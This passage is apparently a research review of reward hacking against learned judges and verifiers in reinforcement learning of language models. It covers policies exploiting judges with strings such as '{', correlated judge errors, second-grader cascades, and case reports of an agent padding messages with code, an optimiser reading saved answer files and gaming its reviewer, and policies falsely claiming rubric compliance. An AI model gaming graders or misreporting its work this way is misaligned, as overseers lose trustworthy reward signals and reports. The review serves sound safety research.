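The judges that accepted tricks passed about a fifth of all answers on the hard problems, which gives an advantage of about 1.8. They passed about two thirds on the easy problems, which gives an advantage of about 0.7.

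### Why a more accurate verifier was easier to exploit

These results help explain a puzzle in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a fixed rule to compare answers with an answer key, but the rule rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form. A small language model then reread the rejected answers and could accept them. Using an ordinary DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion parameters as this second grader raised the policy's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%.

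The team then fine-tuned the second grader to verify answers. Among answers the rule had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But after about 450 training iterations, the policy began answering with "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and its reward jumped while its accuracy collapsed. Even the best version of the policy from that run reached only 55.6% accuracy.

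Lyu and colleagues trained policies against the same two verifiers. On ordinary answers from the policy, the fine-tuned verifier had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for its base model. But it accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, while the base model accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the base model in one. Ordinary answers almost never consist of a single bracket, so a test on them could not have predicted this.

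Averaging over many tricks can also hide how exploitable a judge is. When Huang and colleagues tried a variety of empty symbols, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 30% of them and the base model 24%, which looks like a small difference. But a policy needs only one string that works, and a particular string's acceptance rate can be far from the average for its kind.

Fine-tuning may be only part of the cause, because the prompts also differed. Lyu and colleagues reused the prompts of Huang and colleagues, and only the base model's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings.

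xVerify, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, was the most resistant verifier in both studies. Its smallest version accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of problems. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a larger version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. They suggest that written reasoning gives a trick more opportunity to influence the verdict. This may apply only to comparing short answers with a key, since in Liu and colleagues' experiments with open-ended answers, judges that scored without reasoning were easier to exploit than those that reasoned first.

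### Blocking a trick or adding a second grader

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one trick, and the policy still exploited the judge in all four. In two of them, the rule blocked the trick with the highest false-accept rate, but the policy had exploited a different trick in the original runs and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the trick that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another trick instead, and the exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

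Exposure correctly predicted the first trick in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time and the policy's average answer 26% of the time, so the trick earned little extra reward for training to reinforce.

A second grader could reject many tricks at once. The example below is hypothetical, because Lyu and colleagues used a single judge in each run. It takes the trick that earns 6.1 rewards per step and adds a second grader that must also accept each answer. The last column estimates when exploitation begins, using the curve they fitted to their results: about step 281/x^1.03, where x is the expected number of rewards per step.

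| Second grader | Rewards per step | Predicted start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | Step 43 |
| Passes 90% of what the first accepts | 5.5 | Step 48 |
| Passes 20% of what the first accepts | 1.2 | Step 230 |

The first two rows are almost the same, so a second grader with nearly the same errors requires more computation but adds very little protection. The third row suggests a long delay, though its date is uncertain. No trick that began below 1.9 rewards per step took over in the main runs.

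The stricter grader might even stop the policy from using the trick at all, because with both graders the trick would pass 12% of the time, while the policy could already solve about 17% of the hard problems honestly.

How much a second grader helps depends on the trick. Lyu and colleagues' audit used the same 471 problems for every judge:

| Judge | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
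| Fine-tuned verifier, 1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| Its base model, 1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85% | 3% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | At most 0.4% | At most 0.4% |

Adding the newer and larger Qwen3.6-35B as a second grader alongside Qwen2.5-7B would almost eliminate rewards for "Thought process:". But their acceptances of "{" overlap on at least 54% of the problems, so at least three quarters of the rewards for that trick would remain. Adding the much smaller xVerify would remove nearly all the rewards for both tricks.

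*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* points out that a second grader sees only the errors that have already fooled the first, so its average false-accept rate would not show how often it accepts those errors.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Developers can test judges against known tricks one at a time. For errors nobody has listed, the best available evidence of whether judges share them is how often models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

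*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, they tended to overrate less accurate models, because errors that both models made were marked as right.

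Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this, building on an older measure called error consistency. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. By chance, they are both right or both wrong on 68% of questions. If the observed figure is 84%, their error consistency is

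(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5,

where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that they err on exactly the same questions. The new measure, CAPA, also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option.

The team had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlation between marks and similarity remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers accounted for the accuracy of the judged models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen 41%. Across 130 models, mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. The same bias could affect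 chains like DeepSeek's, where the policy starts from its verifier's weights.

#### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the reference. If φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors and k the number of judges, the panel is worth

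k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%, and all nine judges would be expected to be wrong together on fewer than one pair. They were all wrong on 51. Even when all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, a poor result for any chain that relies on unanimous approval.

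The average judge was wrong on 32% of the pairs. At the measured correlation, when one judge errs on a pair, a second judge errs on it too about 59% of the time. If a trick that fools one judge also fooled a second at that rate, adding the second judge would reduce the 6.1 rewards per step in the earlier example only to about 3.6. The real figure for a given trick could be much higher or lower, as the acceptance rates for "{" show.

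Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the errors they shared. Pairs from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall correlation to 0.46. Kohli tried the standard ways of weighting votes, and the stable ones recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through correlation.

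Ambiguity in the sentences does not explain most of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements, though, because people often differ about such sentences.

#### Whether a different kind of judge helps

Judges with different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares Jev with fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on rubrics that people had already scored. Jev is a classifier that returns probabilities for a set of permitted answers and writes no text. On the errors where Jev was most confident, the language models repeated its wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the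 errors too. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of the fast models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

However, 96% probably overstates how many errors a policy could exploit together. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and the language models all scored the work lower than people did. Shared strictness produces many identical errors but gives a policy nothing to exploit, and GRPO cancels any penalty that is the same for every answer.

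A second stage can also follow a different procedure from the first. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had models judge 300 claims on fixed evidence. In a second stage, which replaced some of the verdicts, models proposed quotations for and against each claim and an auditor assessed them. This raised every judge's accuracy by 3 to 10 points, but also overturned 4 or 5% of the judge's correct verdicts. Auditors that were larger or came from another model family were no more independent of the judge.

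A second model can still notice some things the first overlooks. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%, a modest gain over asking the same model twice. This comparison covers only what reviewers reported and does not test whether they miss the same errors.

None of these studies trained a policy against the judges. Gupta and Joshi found two proposals for combining judges with correlated errors, but nobody had tested either as a reward in reinforcement learning.

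### Errors that work on many problems

Two verifiers with the same error rate can differ greatly as rewards. In *Wrong the Same Way*, a tiny language model learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong answer. The error rate was the same in both versions of the experiment, but in one each problem had its own wrong answer, and in the other all 64 problems shared one. The model had seen a few of the wrong answers before reinforcement learning.

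At the start, about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, but when it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share averaged 16.0% and varied widely between runs. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding it for answering "37" to one multiplication makes "37" more likely on the others. Training pushes that likelihood back down if the verifier rejects "37" on the other problems, but not if it accepts "37" on all of them. The difference between the two versions disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model.

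They then gave a model both kinds of error and compared two repairs that removed equally many accepted wrong answers. Removing the common wrong answer led to 98.7% accuracy after training, compared with 90.9% for removing the scattered ones. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer watching the reward would have seen no problem with either repair.

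The size of these gaps may not carry over to real language models, since the model had only about 100,000 parameters. But the mechanism is plausible for larger models because they also use the same weights for every task. This mechanism suggests that developers should choose a second grader that rejects tricks like "{", which work on many problems, even if another grader would catch more errors in total.

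### What an audit before training can miss

Exposure predicts which trick a policy will exploit first, but another may replace it. In two tests by Lyu and colleagues, the policy initially produced "{" about four times as often as "Thought process:" and exploited "{" first both times. "Thought process:" overtook it 10 steps later in one run and 130 steps later in the other. The judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and "{" on 69%. Once most answers in a group contain "{", only a trick that passes more often can become more common. "Thought process:" had started with fewer than 1.5 expected rewards per step, so a trick with low exposure at the start can still be exploited later in the run.

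An audit also covers only the tricks that someone thought to include. With 4,000 samples from each starting policy, Lyu and colleagues could detect any known trick common enough to spread quickly, but not something like the invented platform rules that fooled several judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Lyu and colleagues also planted their tricks, so their results do not show when a policy would come up with one by itself, as the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment did with "{".

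A judge's error rates can also change with the strength of the model it grades. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. As a policy improves during training, the judge may likewise accept a larger share of its wrong answers, so an error rate measured on early answers could soon be out of date.

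Retraining the judge on known tricks helps for a while. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for strings that fooled a judge and trained it to reject them. The average number of false accepts during policy training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed before did so again. But a new search found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

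## Reports from training and evaluation systems in use

While trying to get something else done, builders of working systems sometimes come across exploits that nobody planted.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, describes a benchmark in which an agent runs errands on a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email and a calendar. People wrote 800 scenarios and recorded the shortest series of changes that completes each one. A verifier compares the agent's actions with that record. Fixed rules check the order and timing of actions and anything with a single right value, such as which email the agent replied to. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judges text that can vary, such as the wording of a message, against the reference text.

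When the team used this verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. In these tasks, the agent answers a question about the phone's contents, and the only action to check is the message containing the answer, so the reward depended heavily on the language model's verdict. The agent began to fill its messages with increasingly complex strings of code. In one example, it had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. Its message said it had counted the events, followed by a long string of template commands that named nobody, and the judge accepted it. The judge had been given the correct answer, as had the judges that accepted a lone "{" in Lyu and colleagues' audit.

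Froger and colleagues had the language model also check the message's style, regardless of the task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. The style check is itself a learned grader, and it probably worked because style is easier to judge. Recognizing that code doesn't read like a message to a user doesn't require following the code. They don't say how long the follow-up experiments ran, which matters because a policy may learn another exploit once a developer blocks the first.

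### Testing the repaired verifier

The team then tested the verifier on cases with known outcomes. They altered a scenario's reference actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, and checked that the verifier responded correctly. These tests are quick to run, but the team notes that they "only catch anticipated behaviors". The team therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand and compared the verifier with a single prompt that gave a language model all the actions and criteria at once.

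| Verifier | Agreement with people | Share of accepted runs that had succeeded | Share of successful runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Rules and narrow checks, Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Rules and narrow checks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 98% | 89% |
| Rules and narrow checks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 96% | 98% | 89% |

The first two rows imply that about 140 of the 450 runs had succeeded. The single prompt accepted roughly 100 failed runs, and the full verifier accepted one or two. Both used the same language model, so the improvement came from giving most of the work to fixed rules and asking the model only narrow questions.

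However, the 450 runs came from agents built on various existing models, which had no particular reason to exploit this verifier. The original version, without the style check, might have scored nearly as well on these runs, because ordinary agents rarely answer in template code.

### Tuning a judge on a few human scores

A developer with only a few labels may be tempted to adjust the judge until it matches those labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the result in a system that improves its own prompts for reviewing contracts, checking compliance and assessing code. A language model rewrites the prompts, and the system keeps a rewrite if the measured pass rate does not fall. No weights change, but repeatedly selecting prompts by a judge's score favours those that benefit from the judge's errors, much as training does.

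One judge rated directories of software from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories, it matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were among the 54, as seems likely, the judge matched 12 of those 15 but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Some of that drop may come from the labels. Senior engineers scored only the 15 directories, and a model scored the other 39. Wahi had first tuned that model to within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. The judge may therefore have disagreed with the model in places where engineers would have agreed with the judge.

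Overfitting is the other likely cause. A judge is meant to show whether a rewritten prompt does the task better or merely fits its test cases. But the judge's own prompt is tuned the same way, with human scores as the test cases. The developer tries several prompts and keeps the one that agrees most with the human scores, and that agreement is partly luck. Suppose 20 unrelated prompts would each agree with people half the time. On 15 items, there is a 30% chance that at least one of them agrees on 12 or more and so looks at least 80% accurate. On 54 items, the chance that any of them reaches 80% is close to zero.

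Real rewrites resemble one another, which reduces the effect of luck. But the optimiser also reads the cases that the judge got wrong and writes rules for them, which can raise agreement on those cases without helping on any others. A meta-verifier tuned on a few graded reports would have the same problem, so adding one would still require labels that weren't used in tuning.

Rewriting the instructions barely improved the judge's results on the full set. Over six rounds, the judge matched between 23 and 28 of the 54 scores. Tighter definitions and score limits for known kinds of defect did not help. The best round came from making the judge write its reasons before its score, which Wahi considers the only reliable gain. However, the judge matched the scores of only three more directories in that round than in the first, and each figure comes from a single run.

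### Rewrites that pleased the judge

In the compliance work, a judge compared the system's reasons for flagging a clause with a human reviewer's reasons. The judge weighted certain terms heavily, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a block of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects.

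Wahi also had another model, called the Teacher, review the text of each rewrite before the system tried it, so the Teacher could not see the rewrite's effects. Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, six rewrites that the Teacher had approved made performance worse, and one cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught these by rerunning the tests and undoing any change that lowered the pass rate.

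Fixed rules can overrule the Teacher's approval, for example by rejecting a rewrite that makes too many edits, tells the system to read files, or changes the required output format. When the Teacher rejects a rewrite, the optimiser gets up to three attempts and keeps a record of the earlier objections. Wahi concedes that a rewrite accepted on the third attempt may only be better at getting the Teacher's approval. The optimiser can therefore end up gaming the Teacher, which was added to guard against gaming.

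An outside check can also mislead the optimiser if its labels are wrong. A faulty import program recorded some violations as compliant, including an agreement that lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly flagged the omission and lost credit for doing so. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the system worse at detecting violations.

### Judges that laboratories train

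Wahi's judges kept the same weights throughout, but Moonshot AI continued training its judge while it trained Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a larger successor.

Moonshot trained K2 on tasks such as mathematics and code using answers and tests that a program could check. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, K2 compared pairs of its own answers using three kinds of rubric: general values such as clarity, criteria that people wrote for particular tasks, and rules against reward hacking. Throughout training, Moonshot updated K2's judging with results from the checkable tasks so that its standards would keep up with the policy.

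Correcting a judge on mathematics is meant to make it a better judge of essays too. Rentschler and Roberts stabilised training with a few true answers, but those answers covered the same kind of question that the policy was learning. K2's judge could become very accurate about code and still overrate a certain style of prose. In describing the method, Moonshot does not compare it with a fixed judge or report how often K2 gamed its own judging. K2 still ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes, so any gaming did not stop people from liking it.

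The rules against reward hacking forbid the model to open with praise for the user or to explain why its answer is good. For requests with detailed instructions, a separate check screens for false claims that the model followed them. Moonshot acknowledges that the rules also discourage hedging, and that the model may therefore sound more certain than it should.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) shows why a developer might want a rule against self-justification. During reinforcement learning, one policy increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when it had left out the derivation or explanation the user wanted. The judge could give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded them with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text, then checked the quotations. Scores fell, and most of the drop came from the regrading, before the researchers checked the quotations.

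Stricter instructions therefore exposed much of this exploit, whereas gpt-oss-120b kept accepting fake refusals even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its prompt several times. But the policy had written the regraded answers for a more lenient judge. A policy trained against the stricter instructions might learn to write passages that look like evidence.

*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending learned judges to coding, search and other agent tasks, in addition to rewards from fixed checks. K2 also served as a verifier for some visual puzzles, so an older model judged a newer one, as Kenton and colleagues expected. To limit hacking, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, but the report gives no figure for their effect. Using several rubrics makes it harder to score well by satisfying one preference, but if the same model applies them all, its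 blind spots remain.

#### A measured gain from a second grader

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and estimates the chance that the new answer is better. During the judge's training, a second grader called MetaRM reduced the judge's reward when it chose the right answer for bad reasons. DeepSeek's meta-verifier similarly reduces a verifier's reward for inventing flaws in proofs.

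In tests over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the judge trained with MetaRM outperformed the one trained without it by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. This comes close to the comparison that DeepSeek did not publish. The consistent gains are encouraging, but they do not show that a policy gamed the judge less, and 200 steps may be too few for gaming to develop.

*R-Align* (2026) describes a MetaRM that checks whether a judge's reasoning captures the main points of a reference judgment. If Step 3.5 Flash used the same design, its top grader had a reference to compare the reasoning with, like the expert notes that Kong and colleagues supplied. In that case, the benefit might be smaller for a meta-verifier without a reference.

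#### Checking a judge with itself

Some developers check their results only with the judge used in training. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge reads a source document and a rubric, while the policy sees only the question. The judge's scores rose on both the training questions and a held-out set. The researchers present this as evidence that the gains extended beyond the training questions, but say they have not yet compared the judge with people or other judges.

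But a policy that had learned to claim success in every answer would do so on the held-out questions too, and the same judge would reward it there.

*CARE* (2026) proposes updating the rubric during training as new hacks appear. It defines a hack as an answer whose true quality is much lower than that of an "anchor", another answer with a similar rubric score. For instance, if a padded medical answer and an accurate one both score 0.8, the rubric needs a new criterion that separates them. This can correct omissions in a rubric, but it requires a way to tell that the anchor is better. If another learned judge makes that comparison, the policy may learn to exploit that judge's errors too.

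*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) finds that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can either suppress the hacking or teach the policy to evade the monitor, depending on how developers apply the penalty.

### How builders noticed the exploits

Case reports can establish that exploits arise in working systems and that a particular fix stopped a particular exploit, but they include only the exploits that someone found, so they cannot show how many went unnoticed. The reported exploits tended to leave obvious traces. For example, anyone who read the Gaia2 agent's messages could see that they were nonsense.

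In an early version of Wahi's system, the optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing scores in the required format, so the software filled in a 3 every time. Since people's scores also tended to be near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric. A person discovered the problem when checking the result.

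In another exploit, agents reviewing contracts found saved copies of the expected answers and scored 47 out of 47. A mistake in one case accidentally exposed this, because passing it required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest review would do. Without access to the files, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases.

Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This should also catch a trick that makes a judge accept anything. It would miss a policy that adds persuasive padding to plausible answers, since the padding might not be enough to pass an impossible case. Wahi also notes that a policy that exploits the judge selectively could fail the planted case to avoid detection.

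Developers could estimate how many hacks they had missed by having people read a random sample of the outputs that the graders accepted. The sample would have to be large, because even if readers found no hacks in 100 accepted outputs, the true share could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. In a training step with 256 accepted answers, that would be seven or eight rewarded hacks. On hard problems, Lyu and colleagues saw tricks take over from a starting rate of about two per step.
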